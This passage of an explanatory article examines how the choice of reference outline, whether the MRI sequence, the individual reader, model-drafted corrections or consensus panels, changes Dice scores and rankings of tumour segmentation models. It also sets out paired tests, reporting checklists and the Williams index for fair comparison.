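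The choice of reference affected individual patients' scores more than those medians suggest. The median reference spread was 0.075, larger than the 0.053 gap between the highest and lowest medians, because the most favourable reference differed from patient to patient. The spread exceeded 0.05 in 71% of patients and 0.10 in 30%. Surface Dice with a 1 mm tolerance had a larger median spread, 0.107.

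The reference spread, which is the gap between a model's best and worst scores against different references, tends to widen as references are added, so it means little unless the number of references is also given. If the scores behaved like random draws from one normal distribution, the expected spread would be 1.5 times as large with three references as with two, and about twice as large with five as with two.

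The contrast outline was the largest of the three in 199 of the 277 patients, and typically 12% to 17% larger than the other two. Contrast agent makes tissue at the tumour's margin visible, so the radiologist was outlining partly different tissue. Pandilova and colleagues therefore treat the three outlines as equally acceptable references. Size explains only part of the disagreement. If the plain T1 outline lay entirely inside a contrast outline 12% larger, the two would have a Dice score of 0.94, but the observed median was 0.773.

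Organisers could avoid the problem by having radiologists draw one outline with all the sequences in view, which is closer to how doctors read such scans. That is a reasonable way to choose a reference, but with only one outline, nobody could later measure how much the choice had affected the scores.

### How much of the spread comes from moving outlines between scans

To compare outlines from two sequences, a program must align the scans (registration) and then redraw one outline on the other scan's voxel grid (resampling). Both steps can lower the Dice score even if the radiologist drew the same edge twice. After both steps, outlines of the same tumour on two sequences had a median Dice score of 0.783, while two radiologists working on the same sequence reached about 0.90.

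Tumour volume is a check that needs neither step, since each volume comes from its own scan. In the 30 double-read patients, volumes differed by a median of 10.9% between sequences and 5.7% between radiologists, a difference that faulty alignment can't have caused.

To measure the loss from resampling, Pandilova and colleagues took one outline, redrew the same shape on the other sequence's grid, and brought it back by exactly reversing the alignment. The median Dice score after this round trip was 0.955, where 1 would mean no loss, so resampling lowered the score by about 0.045, roughly a fifth of the shortfall between sequences. The loss was greatest where the two sequences had slices at different positions.

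They then put one radiologist's outline through the same round trip before comparing it with the other radiologist's, so that both comparisons had the same disadvantage. In the double-read patients, agreement between radiologists had exceeded agreement between sequences by a median of 0.129. With this change, the gap fell to 0.083.

Registration error is harder to isolate. Five of the 827 alignments failed badly, moving the tumour by 23 to 131 mm, but leaving them out changed the median agreement by only 0.001. A more flexible method, which can also stretch and skew the scan, failed in 11% of pairs and changed agreement by 0.002 in the rest. Both methods could still make the same error, so some of the remaining 0.083 may come from misalignment.

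These technical losses had less effect on the models' scores. Resampling a model's own reference onto another grid and back changed the model's median score by at most 0.004. After allowing for that loss, the models scored 0.026 to 0.048 lower against outlines from another sequence than against outlines from their own sequence.

### Why changing the radiologist mattered less

In the double-read patients, switching from one radiologist's outline to the other's moved a model's score by a median of 0.012 to 0.016. Switching sequences moved it by 0.042 to 0.050, about three times as much, partly because each model scored highest on the sequence it was trained on. With the reference from that sequence left out, switching sequences still moved the score about twice as much as switching radiologists.

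Switching between the radiologists' outlines barely changed a model's score, even though the outlines had a Dice score of only 0.90 with each other. This is because some of the model's voxels stop matching the reference when the radiologist changes, but others start to match, and the two effects largely cancel.

In the running example, a model that marks all 1,200 voxels scores about 0.947 against each of two readers who are equally likely to mark border voxels. If one reader marks border voxels with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, their agreement hardly drops, but the model scores 0.983 against the first and 0.909 against the second. The reference spread therefore depends mainly on consistent differences in what people include, and inter-reader agreement can't predict it. The throat data fit this pattern, since the two radiologists' volumes showed no detectable consistent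 difference, while the contrast outlines were consistently larger.

The three-to-one ratio shouldn't be expected elsewhere, because the two radiologists worked at the same centre and agreed better than most of the pairs described earlier. The dataset's creators also did not explain how they chose the 30 patients, who on average had earlier-stage disease than the rest. Changing the radiologist could easily matter more where radiologists follow different conventions, for instance on whether to include dead tissue inside a tumour.

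### Three models that changed places

A shift of 0.05 would be harmless on a leaderboard if it affected every model equally. At first sight, the three models in the throat study suggest that it doesn't:

| Model learned from | Score against T1 outlines | Score against T2 outlines | Score against contrast outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.726 | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| T2 | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.679 |
| Contrast T1 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.744 |

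The top-ranked model changes with the reference, and it is always the one trained on outlines from the same source as that reference. The extra score a model gets from this match is an own-reference advantage, and it doesn't show which model is better.

With three references, every pair of models has one neutral reference that neither model learned from. For the T1 and T2 models, this is the contrast outlines. On the neutral references, the median differences between the models in each pair were 0.004, 0.022 and 0.019, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The apparent changes in ranking disappeared, but the models may still differ in quality, since one interval included differences of up to 0.049.

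Testing whether a ranking holds when the reference changes requires two models that really differ. Pandilova and colleagues retrained the T1 model on 68 of the 135 patients and compared it with the model trained on all of them. The full model led by a median of 0.022 per patient against the T1 outlines, 0.018 against the T2 outlines and 0.026 against the contrast outlines, and all three intervals excluded zero. The lead held even though the reference spread was about three times its size. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and retraining the full version moved its median score by 0.006 to 0.021. The result therefore shows that one particular model beat another whichever reference was used, but not how much the extra training data helped.

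The ranking of two nnU-Net configurations also changed with the reference. The configuration that processes the scan as a volume scored 0.726 against the T1 outlines, and the one that works slice by slice scored 0.722. Against the contrast outlines, they scored 0.673 and 0.676 respectively. None of the differences was close to statistical significance.

### Earlier evidence that references reorder algorithms

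Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013) had already found that rankings could change with the reference on other kinds of image. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* ranked four algorithms on each of four tasks: finding boundaries in everyday photographs, cracks in the ground, landslides, and blood vessels in the retina. The references were individual annotators' outlines and outlines merged in several ways. Three of the tasks each produced three different rankings, and one vessel-finding algorithm came second, third or last depending on the reference.

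The landslide ranking never changed. The annotators on that task had Dice scores of 0.72 to 0.86 with one another, compared with 0.25 to 0.60 for the cracks. The best algorithm also stayed first in all but one case, and Lampert and colleagues attributed this stability to its large lead. The exception was on the crack task, when a reference requiring agreement from three-quarters of the 13 annotators put a different algorithm first. None of the annotators' own outlines gave that ranking, so a consensus reference doesn't necessarily reflect how the individual outlines rank the algorithms. Each ranking used only one image or a small set of images, so some of the swaps may have been between algorithms that were practically tied.

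In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) recomputed the rankings from the 2015 medical segmentation contests that had used several annotators, which gave 13 pairs of annotators to compare. The rankings differed within two of the 13 pairs with the Dice score, six with the Hausdorff distance, and eight with its 95th-percentile version.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Its lowest value for the Dice score was 0.78, equivalent to reversing the order of 5 of the 45 possible pairs among ten algorithms. For the Hausdorff distance, the lowest value was −0.02, so the two annotators' rankings were essentially unrelated. But ten of the 13 annotator pairs came from a single task with five annotators, so the percentages describe very few competitions.

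In the same reanalysis, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the choice of test scans could change rankings just as much. When they repeatedly resampled them, the winner by Dice score stayed first every time in only 21% of tasks.

Later work has mostly examined parts of the problem. In *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker found that replacing STAPLE with a weighted vote changed the ranking of six pathologists by their agreement with the consensus on prostate cancer grades. They could not test the competing algorithms in the same way because the competition's organisers had published individual annotations only for the training images.

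When a study sets a minimum score for including models, the choice of reference can also affect which models are compared. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) rescored the same predictions for two structures at the back of the eye against six raters and a consensus. Its main finding held against every rater. But it excluded models that scored below 0.30, and for one of the structures, a model that met this cutoff against the consensus fell below it against four of the six raters.

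None of this shows how often changing the reference reverses the ranking of clearly different tumour models. Pandilova and colleagues point out that their comparison did not test this for models with different architectures.

### Most published leads come without error bars

It makes sense to check whether a method's lead holds with different patients before checking whether it holds with a different reference. Few papers provide the information needed to do this, as the survey by El Jurdi and colleagues showed for journals. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) checked all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. Only one reported confidence intervals, and more than half gave no measure of variability.

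For 77 of those papers, they estimated the missing intervals from the mean Dice score and the number of test scans. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap of 0.01 between the best and second-best methods. In 65% of the papers, the second-best method's mean score was inside the best method's interval.

That comparison doesn't quite test whether one method is better, because both methods usually run on the same scans. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues allowed for this in a follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). They estimated that in 53% of the segmentation papers they could analyse, the probability that the second method was really at least as good as the first exceeded 5%. The median test set had 62 images, and they calculated that establishing a lead of 0.01 would take about ten times as many. They had to assume typical values for figures the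 papers left out, so the estimate describes the field better than any single paper.

Regulators are stricter than conferences. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when companies submit AI-based devices for approval, according to André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They tested several ways of calculating intervals on 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval could require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and how the study summarised it.

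### Why a lead smaller than the spread can be real

A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each scan and then averages the differences. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as a difficult scan or an ungenerous reference, cancels out. The standard error of the average difference is

√[(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B) / n]

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, r is the correlation between their scores across scans, and n is the number of scans. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.15 and there are 62 scans. If the scores are uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 0.054. With a correlation of 0.67, the typical value in the follow-up study, it is 0.031. With a correlation of 0.95, which two versions of one network might reach, it is 0.012, which is small enough to detect a lead of 0.02.

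Gibson, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Designing image segmentation studies*, worked out how many scans such a comparison needs. For small leads, their formula is approximately

n = f × (t_α + t_β)² × ψ / δ²

The lead, δ, is the difference between the two models' shares of correctly labelled voxels, and ψ is the share of voxels on which the models disagree. The two t values depend on the error rates the researchers will accept, and f reflects how strongly errors cluster within a scan. For the same lead, comparing two models that disagree on four times as many voxels requires about four times as many scans.

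Whether the lead also survives a different reference depends on where the models differ. In the running example, compare three models against a reader who includes the whole border and a reader who leaves it out:

| Model's outline | Reader who includes the border | Reader who leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A: core and border | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| B: the same, but missing 50 core voxels | 0.979 | 0.769 |
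| C: core only | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Model A scores only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than model B, while A's own score changes by 0.20 depending on which reader's outline is the reference. Even so, A scores higher than B against both readers' outlines. It would do so against any outline that includes the whole core, because B's only extra mistakes are in tissue on which all the readers agree. Models A and C differ only in the disputed border, so which of them ranks higher depends entirely on whose outline is used.

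Real images can behave like the first pair. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Observer Choice and Threshold Selection in Retinal Vessel Segmentation*, tested two methods on 28 photographs of the retina, each annotated by two observers. Switching the reference from the first observer's annotations to the second's lowered one method's Dice score from 0.737 to 0.711 and the other's from 0.720 to 0.693. Both scores fell by about 0.026, so the lead stayed at about 0.017. This was a favourable case for a stable ranking, because the two methods are closely related and both were trained on the first observer's annotations.

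### A working rule for close results

When two models' scores on a leaderboard differ by less than the reference spread, their order should count as provisional until someone has checked it against every available reference. This means computing the paired difference between the models for each reference, with a confidence interval. If every interval excludes zero in the same direction, the lead holds for those references, however small it is. If different models clearly lead on different references, there is no overall order, and the organisers have to say which reference suits the intended use and why. If the intervals include zero, the test did not separate the models.

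A lead larger than the spread can also reverse when the reference changes. Model A leads model C by 0.20 against the first reader and trails by 0.20 against the second, although each has a spread of 0.20. The size of a lead guarantees the order only when it exceeds the sum of the two models' spreads. For two models with spreads like those in the throat study, the lead would have to be about 0.15, which is rare between serious competitors.

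The proper way to test whether a change of reference altered one method's lead over another is to subtract the lead under one reference from the lead under the other on each scan. A common mistake is to conclude that the reference changed the ranking because the lead was significant against one reference and not the other. The two leads may be almost the same size, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a language benchmark, which found a change of 2.95 points (95% interval 1.97 to 3.87). For Hindi, the change was enough to reverse which of two outputs scored higher.

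If a benchmark has only one outline per scan, nobody can run these checks on the full test set. A double-read subset still gives an estimate of the spread between readers if the organisers publish both outlines. Without both outlines for at least some scans, a close result applies only to the reference used.

### Eight things to report

Pandilova and colleagues end with a list of eight items for anyone who publishes results on a dataset with more than one admissible reference. The items concern how one model's score depends on the reference. A leaderboard compares models, so it would also need the paired differences between them.

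1. The scan or sequence that supplied each reference, and who drew the outline.
2. Whether the readers worked independently or together, or whether someone transferred outlines from one scan to another.
3. The model's score against every available reference.
4. The score against the least favourable reference, shown beside the others.
5. The reference spread for individual patients, as a distribution and not just an average.
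6. Inter-reader agreement on the same cases, if the dataset has a double-read subset.
7. Measures of boundary and volume error as well as overlap.
8. The registration and resampling methods, how much agreement is lost in moving outlines between grids, and how much the result changes with a different alignment method.

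## Models scored by the reader who taught them

Each of the three throat-cancer models scored highest against outlines from the MRI sequence it had learned from. Similarly, a model can score highest against the reader whose outlines it was trained on. Training adjusts a network to maximise the overlap between its output and the training outlines. If one reader drew all of them, the network learns that reader's consistent habits, such as leaving a generous margin or excluding a tumour's dead centre, but not the random slips.

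Suppose reader A marks each border voxel in the running example with probability 0.9, and reader B with probability 0.3. The outline with the best expected score against A includes the whole border, and the best one against B includes only the core, so two well-trained models, one trained on each reader, would draw roughly those outlines.

| Outline being scored | Against reader A | Against reader B |
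|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 0.983 | 0.868 |
| Model trained on B | 0.816 | 0.930 |
| New outline by A | 0.969 | 0.873 |
| New outline by B | 0.873 | 0.909 |

With A as the reference, the model trained on A's outlines scores 0.110 higher than reader B. The model has only copied how A draws borders, but a press release could describe this result as outperforming a radiologist.

Averaging each model's lead on its own reference in the table measures the own-reference advantage. The model trained on A leads by 0.167 against A's outlines, and the model trained on B leads by 0.062 against B's, for an average of 0.115. Averaging largely cancels differences in quality, because a better model has a larger lead on its own reference and reduces its rival's lead on the other. The same calculation on the throat models' median scores gives 0.03 to 0.06.

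Some recent methods try to model these habits. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) treats the log-odds that a reader marks a voxel as a value determined by the image, plus a shift whose average and variance are specific to the reader. The average shift represents the reader's habit, and the variance represents their inconsistency. Like STAPLE, the method can't detect a habit that every reader shares. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) surveys networks that imitate individual experts, including some that take the expert's identity as an input. Benchmark organisers who accept such a network should state which expert it imitated in the test.

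### A lung cancer model and its expert

In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues (2022) built a model to outline lung tumours and affected lymph nodes on CT. Much of the training data came from a single radiation oncologist. They tested the model on several groups of patients, and a user first clicked on the tumour to mark its location.

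| Who drew the test outlines | Patients | Median Dice score | Median surface Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training expert | 136 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Other physicians at the same hospital | 387 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Physicians in a trial at 185 institutions | 403 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Two radiologists, for patients in California | 142 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The Dice score fell by 0.13 when other physicians at the same hospital supplied the outlines, then hardly changed when the patients came from elsewhere. If unfamiliar scanners had been the main problem, the larger drop should have come with the patients from elsewhere. Hosny and colleagues suggest that physicians' preferences and experience may explain the pattern. The steep fall in surface Dice also fits this explanation, since a consistently different margin would put much of the edge outside that metric's 1.9 mm tolerance.

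The drop of 0.13 does not isolate the advantage a model gets from being scored against the reader who taught it, because the first two groups contained different patients. The other physicians may also have been less consistent than the expert, which would lower any model's score. A score of about 0.70 may be close to what a person would get, since eight radiation oncologists who outlined 14 of the trial's patients from scratch had a median score of 0.70 against the trial's outlines.

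The model's most favourable result came from 20 patients whose tumours were outlined by six readers, including the expert whose outlines had trained it. Pairs of readers had a median Dice score of 0.83, while the model scored 0.91 against the expert. Hosny and colleagues report this as a significant improvement over the inter-reader benchmark. But the model was compared only with the person it had learned from, while ten of the 15 possible pairs of readers did not include that person. Scoring the model against the other five readers would remove this advantage. The scans also came from the Dutch clinic that had supplied more than half of the patients used to develop the model.

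Comparing the model with the expert's own consistency is more informative. The expert outlined 21 patients twice, three months apart, and the two sets of outlines had a median Dice score of 0.88. The model scored 0.86 against the first set. It had therefore learned to imitate this expert about as closely as the expert could repeat the work, which is an achievement, but a narrower one than outperforming radiation oncologists in general. The investigators acknowledge that relying on one expert may have biased the model.

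### Two sets of outlines for the same prostates

*Label-set impact on deep learning-based prostate segmentation on MRI* (Meglič, Sunoqrot and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem of different patients by using 198 scans that two institutions had each outlined separately. The target was the prostate rather than a tumour, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cancers with blurred edges. The median Dice score between the two sets of outlines was 0.891, and the outlines in set A were typically about 9% larger than those in set B.

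The investigators trained the same kind of network twice on the same 148 scans, once with each set of outlines, and tested both versions on the other 50. Each version scored significantly higher against outlines from the set it was trained on. Only the outlines differed between the two versions, unlike in the lung study.

They also trained a pair of models on all 198 scans and tested them on 233 patients from a Norwegian hospital, where a radiology resident had drawn the reference outlines. The model trained on set A typically drew the prostate 6.7% larger than the resident did, and the model trained on set B drew it 3.7% smaller. Each model had therefore reproduced its reader's habits on scans from a new hospital. Their median Dice scores were 0.933 and 0.916.

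The resident's outlines weren't necessarily neutral, even though the resident had no part in either training set. Radiologists had reviewed set A and radiation oncologists had reviewed set B. Hosny and colleagues point out that radiologists define a tumour by its anatomy, while radiation oncologists have the treatment in mind. The resident's training may have been closer to that of the people who prepared set A, which could explain some of the lead of the model trained on that set.

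### References that begin as a model's output

Many organisers save time by running a model first and asking readers to correct its output. *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Maleki, Amiruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain metastasis competition in which most reference outlines began as drafts from nnU-Net. Medical students and neuroradiologists corrected the drafts, and more senior neuroradiologists checked the result.

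Someone correcting a draft outline looks for places where it is wrong enough to change. Where the tumour's border is ambiguous, the outline doesn't look clearly wrong, so it tends to stay as drafted.

Suppose a draft marks all 1,200 voxels in the running example. The usual readers would mark each border voxel with probability 0.7 when drawing freehand. Suppose also that, when correcting the draft, they delete only half of the border voxels they would have left out freehand. Each border voxel then stays in the corrected outline with probability 0.85.

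| Outline being scored | Freehand reference | Corrected reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model that made the draft | 0.947 | 0.974 |
| Rival model that marks only the core | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Second reader, drawing freehand | 0.922 | 0.935 |
| Second reader, correcting the same draft | 0.935 | 0.955 |

Agreement between the two readers rises from 0.922 to 0.955 when both correct the same model-drawn draft, although neither has changed their mind about where the border lies. The score of the model that drew the draft rises by 0.027, as would the score of any other model that draws in the same way, while the rival model's score falls by 0.026. This effect could favour entries built on nnU-Net in the metastasis competition.

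The problem is clearest when corrected drafts are the only reference. In *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas* (Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026), 98 physicians reviewed a commercial program's outlines on 653 MRI scans, mostly of slow-growing brain tumours. The program's average Dice score against the approved outlines was 0.877. In 51 cases with more than one reviewer, the reviewers scored 0.875 against each other. Fathallah-Shaykh and colleagues, whose affiliations include the software's maker, take these similar scores as a sign that the program is accurate.

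Both figures describe corrections to the same draft. The 0.877 measures how much the reviewers changed, so the program would have scored 1 if they had approved everything without looking. The figure doesn't show how close the program came to what the physicians would have drawn on an unmarked scan.

The reviewers do seem to have made real corrections. If two reviewers had changed entirely different voxels, every change would count as a disagreement, and their shortfall from 1 would be about twice the draft's 0.123. The actual shortfall was 0.125, which implies that about half of each reviewer's changes matched the other's. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of scans, but shared changes suggest that the draft had visible faults. The corrections also affected the diagnosis. In seven patients whose abnormality was probably not a glioma, the program's uncorrected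 volumes indicated growth in three, and the corrected volumes in none.

### Corrected outlines compared with freehand ones

Measuring a draft outline's influence on readers requires the same readers to outline the same scans with and without the draft. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two radiation oncologists outlined the prostate freehand, then corrected a commercial program's outlines two months later. Correcting the program's outlines raised the Dice score between the two oncologists from 0.78 to 0.89.

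A panel of three experts also agreed on a reference outline for each patient, which allowed a second comparison on 25 patients:

| Outline | First oncologist against the panel | Second oncologist against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected draft | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Corrected draft | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Freehand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

When the oncologists corrected the draft instead of drawing freehand, they agreed more with each other but less with the panel. Their corrections closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the draft's score and their freehand score. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the corrected outlines overlapped with the panel's about as well as the freehand ones did, or slightly better.

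The evidence comes from two readers and one program. The panel included two prostate radiation oncologists, and it is unclear from the published description whether they were the two readers being tested. If they were, their own habits would have biased them towards the freehand outlines.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have shown automation bias, relying on the program's output without checking it enough, or may have judged the draft good enough for treatment and not worth more time. The second explanation is reasonable, because when the investigators replanned the radiotherapy for each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's criteria. The cause hardly matters for a benchmark, since the reference outline ends up closer to the draft either way.

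Other experiments have found no such loss. In the lung study, the eight radiation oncologists also corrected the model's outlines for ten trial patients, without being told where the outlines came from. Their median score against the trial's outlines was 0.69, compared with 0.70 for freehand work on other patients. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists judged whether freehand and corrected outlines of 96 structures were acceptable. They accepted only the corrected version in eight cases and only the freehand version in four. That difference could easily be chance, but 12 cases are too few to detect anything except a strong preference. A corrected outline can also be acceptable while still following the draft.

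Higher agreement between readers doesn't show that their outlines are more accurate. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* covers 25 studies, nearly all of which found that readers agreed more after correcting drafts. For tumours of the upper throat, the Dice score between eight oncologists rose from 0.70 to 0.80. According to the review, greater consistency may reflect a shared error, and the prostate study above was the only one of the 25 to test explicitly for automation bias.

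The pull is probably stronger for some readers than for others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked a program's entries in tables of emissions data, a task with definite right answers. The participants showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Those with more negative attitudes to AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

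### Why organisers use drafts anyway

Specialists start from a model's draft mainly to save time. The oncologists in the lung study took a median of 15.5 minutes to outline a patient freehand and 5.4 minutes to correct the model's outline. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, a study of cervical cancer, drafts cut the median time for a full set of organs and treatment areas from 82 minutes to 51. The glioma reviewers needed an average of 2.9 minutes per scan. The metastasis competition has 1,778 cases, many of which would probably have no outline if specialists had to draw every one from scratch.

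Drafts can also help a tired reader, who may overlook a metastasis a few millimetres across but is less likely to miss one that a program has already marked. To avoid losing small metastases, Maleki and colleagues combined drafts from three versions of nnU-Net under a rule that could include tumour even if only a minority of them had marked it. Readers then had to delete false marks, which is easier than noticing a metastasis that the draft had missed.

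Consistency is also useful. In the cervical cancer study, oncologists from other institutions scored 0.76 on average against the original hospital's outlines when working freehand and 0.82 when they started from drafts. The drafts may have reduced mistakes or led the oncologists to adopt the software's conventions. A hospital may want a shared convention for treatment planning. In training data, a modest bias towards the draft is often acceptable if it means many more scans can be outlined. Test sets justify more freehand work because they are smaller and are used to choose between models.

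### An outside reader and a freehand subset

At least one reader who supplies test outlines should have had no part in the training data. That reader should get the same written instructions as the other readers and should not see any model's output. Organisers can then report the model's score against both the training reader and the outside reader on the same scans. A drop in score with the outside reader shows how much the first score depended on using the reader whose outlines trained the model, though it doesn't prove that the model is poor. If the competing models were trained on different readers' outlines, the ranking should use a reference from a reader whose outlines trained none of them.

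An outside reference can change a study's conclusion even if it is no closer to the truth. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model's help. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with help when scored against labels from the collection used to train the model. A separate panel of a radiologist and two trainees called 23 of the images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a change that was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the indeterminate images, where the model's help moved students' answers towards the collection's labels. But the panel members agreed only slightly with one another when grading independently, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel's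 standard is correct.

When reference outlines begin as model drafts, organisers can check their records for warning signs. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends tracking the Dice score and the time radiologists spend on corrections. If an unchanged model's score rises while correction time falls, the radiologists may be relying on it too much. A more direct test is to make drafts with two models and assign one at random to each scan. If corrected outlines are consistently closer to whichever draft the reader saw, the draft is influencing the reference.

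That test shows that a pull exists, but measuring how far it moves a model's score requires freehand outlines, though only for a random subset of the test scans. The same readers should outline these scans twice, several weeks apart, once freehand and once by correction, starting with freehand for half of the scans. For each scan, the organisers subtract the model's score against the freehand outline from its score against the corrected one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, 30 scans give a 95% margin of error of about 0.019, small enough to detect the gain of 0.027 in the worked example.

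The 2025 metastasis competition already has suitable data, since neuroradiologists outlined 75 of its test cases both freehand and by correcting nnU-Net drafts. If they remembered their freehand outlines when correcting the drafts, the comparison would understate how much the drafts influenced them. Scoring every entry against both kinds of outline would show whether the top entries still lead when scored against the freehand outlines. If they don't, the freehand ranking is the safer one to report, even with a wider margin of error.

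## Comparing a model with the readers on equal terms

A claim that a model performs as well as radiologists depends on comparing the model's score with the readers' score. The comparison is fair only if both scores are measured on the same scans and against the same kind of reference. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions, which can bias the result in favour of either the model or the readers.

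### Readers scored against their own outlines

A common mistake is to merge the readers' outlines into a consensus reference and then score the same readers against it. Each reader is then scored partly against their own outline, which gives the readers an advantage over the model.

Suppose three readers in the running example vote on each border voxel. A voxel counts as shared between one of them and the vote if that reader marks it and at least one of the other two does too. The probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.637, so the reader's expected score is

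2 × (800 + 400 × 0.637) / (1,080 + 1,113.6) = 2,109.6 / 2,193.6 = 0.962

An equally good reader outside the panel scores 0.930, as calculated earlier. The panel member scores higher because the other two members disagree on about 168 of the 400 voxels. On those voxels the panel member's own mark decides the vote, so it always matches the reference.

A model exactly as good as a reader would therefore score 0.032 lower. Even the model that marks all 1,200 voxels, which agrees with individual readers better than they agree with each other, would only score about the same as a reader, at 0.963 against 0.962. The model's disadvantage shrinks slowly as the panel gets larger.

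| Readers in the vote | Score of a reader in the panel | Score of an equally good outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| 9 | 0.950 | 0.939 |

The advantage of being included in the vote grows as readers disagree more. In the first two BraTS contests, up to four readers outlined each of 65 brain tumour scans. *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)* (2014) reports Dice scores between readers of 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the part of the tumour. If the core in the running example shrinks to 200 voxels and the border widens to 1,000, the Dice score between two readers falls to 0.77, which is within that range. A reader then scores 0.889 against a three-reader vote that includes them and 0.795 against a vote of three others, an unearned advantage of 0.09.

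The BraTS organisers warned that a reader's score against the merged outline was probably too optimistic, because the reader had contributed to that outline, so they compared the algorithms' scores with the scores between pairs of readers instead. This comparison still favours the algorithms, though by less, because they were scored against the merged outline, which is usually easier to match than a single reader's. In the example with the wide border, the same outline from an outsider scores 0.795 against the vote but only 0.767 against one reader.

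The same question arises with newer studies. *Evaluation of AI‐based segmentation and synthetic CT generation for MRI‐only prostate radiotherapy* compares a commercial program with the average of five observers, scoring them all against the same STAPLE consensus. If the observers' outlines were used to build that consensus, the program was at a disadvantage.

### Leaving the reader out

The remedy is to score each reader against a leave-one-out reference, which is a consensus of the other readers' outlines. With four readers, the organisers merge the outlines of readers B, C and D, score reader A against the result, and do the same for the other three. They then score the model against the same four references and average the results. In the running example, a reader and an equally good model both get 0.930.

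The model should be scored against the same leave-one-out references as the readers, not against the full consensus. With three readers, leaving one out leaves two, and a majority vote of two is the intersection of their outlines. A reader scores 0.903 against that intersection. If the organisers score an equally good model against the full three-reader vote, it gets 0.930 and seems to beat the readers by 0.027. An even number of readers suits this method better, because leaving one out leaves an odd number and so avoids ties.

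STAPLE must be rerun for each reader left out, because each reader's outline affects the performance estimates for all the others. A reference agreed at a consensus meeting can't be rebuilt this way, because nobody can remove one reader's influence on the discussion. Organisers who use a consensus reference should score a reader who did not attend the meeting.

### The Williams index

A simpler approach does away with the consensus and works only with pairs of outlines. The Williams index, which dates from 1976, divides the model's average agreement with the readers by the readers' average agreement with one another:

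W = (mean Dice between the model and each reader) / (mean Dice between pairs of readers)

According to *On Evaluating Brain Tissue Classifiers without a Ground Truth* (Bouix, Martin-Fernandez and colleagues, 2007), an index above 1 means that the model agrees with the readers at least as well as they agree among themselves. In the running example, the index is 0.947 / 0.922 = 1.03 for the model that marks everything and 0.851 / 0.922 = 0.92 for the model that marks only the core.

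The index depends on the overlap measure. Using Jaccard instead of Dice lowers the core-only model's index to 0.741 / 0.856 = 0.87, although neither the model nor the readers have changed.

Bouix and colleagues used the index to score eleven programs that sort brain MRI voxels into tissue types, comparing each program with the others on forty scans. They then checked the results against a few scans that experts had traced. The two evaluations gave almost the same information, including the ranking, but the experts' tracings contained some detail that the programs had missed. Bouix and colleagues also warn that a group of similar methods biases the agreement towards itself. A panel of radiologists who trained together would have the same effect, because they would agree closely and a model that followed a different but equally accepted convention would get a low index.

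### The interchangeability difference

The Williams index is a single ratio, and a benchmark should also report how far chance could have moved it. In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (2025), Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a version with a confidence interval. They adapted a test that radiologists already used to judge whether one imaging method can replace another.

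Their measure is the interchangeability difference, the model's average disagreement with the readers minus the readers' average disagreement with one another. Disagreement is one minus the Dice score. For one scan with k readers, the difference is

d = (1/k) Σ (1 − Dice of model and reader i) − [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σ (1 − Dice of readers i and j)

The first sum runs over the k readers and the second over the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of readers. The ones cancel, so d is the readers' mean agreement with one another minus the model's mean agreement with them. Suppose the three pairs among three readers score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.76, a mean of 0.80, and the model scores 0.78, 0.74 and 0.82 against the three readers, a mean of 0.78. Then d is 0.02. A positive value means the model's outlines match the readers' outlines less closely, on average, than the readers' outlines match one another.

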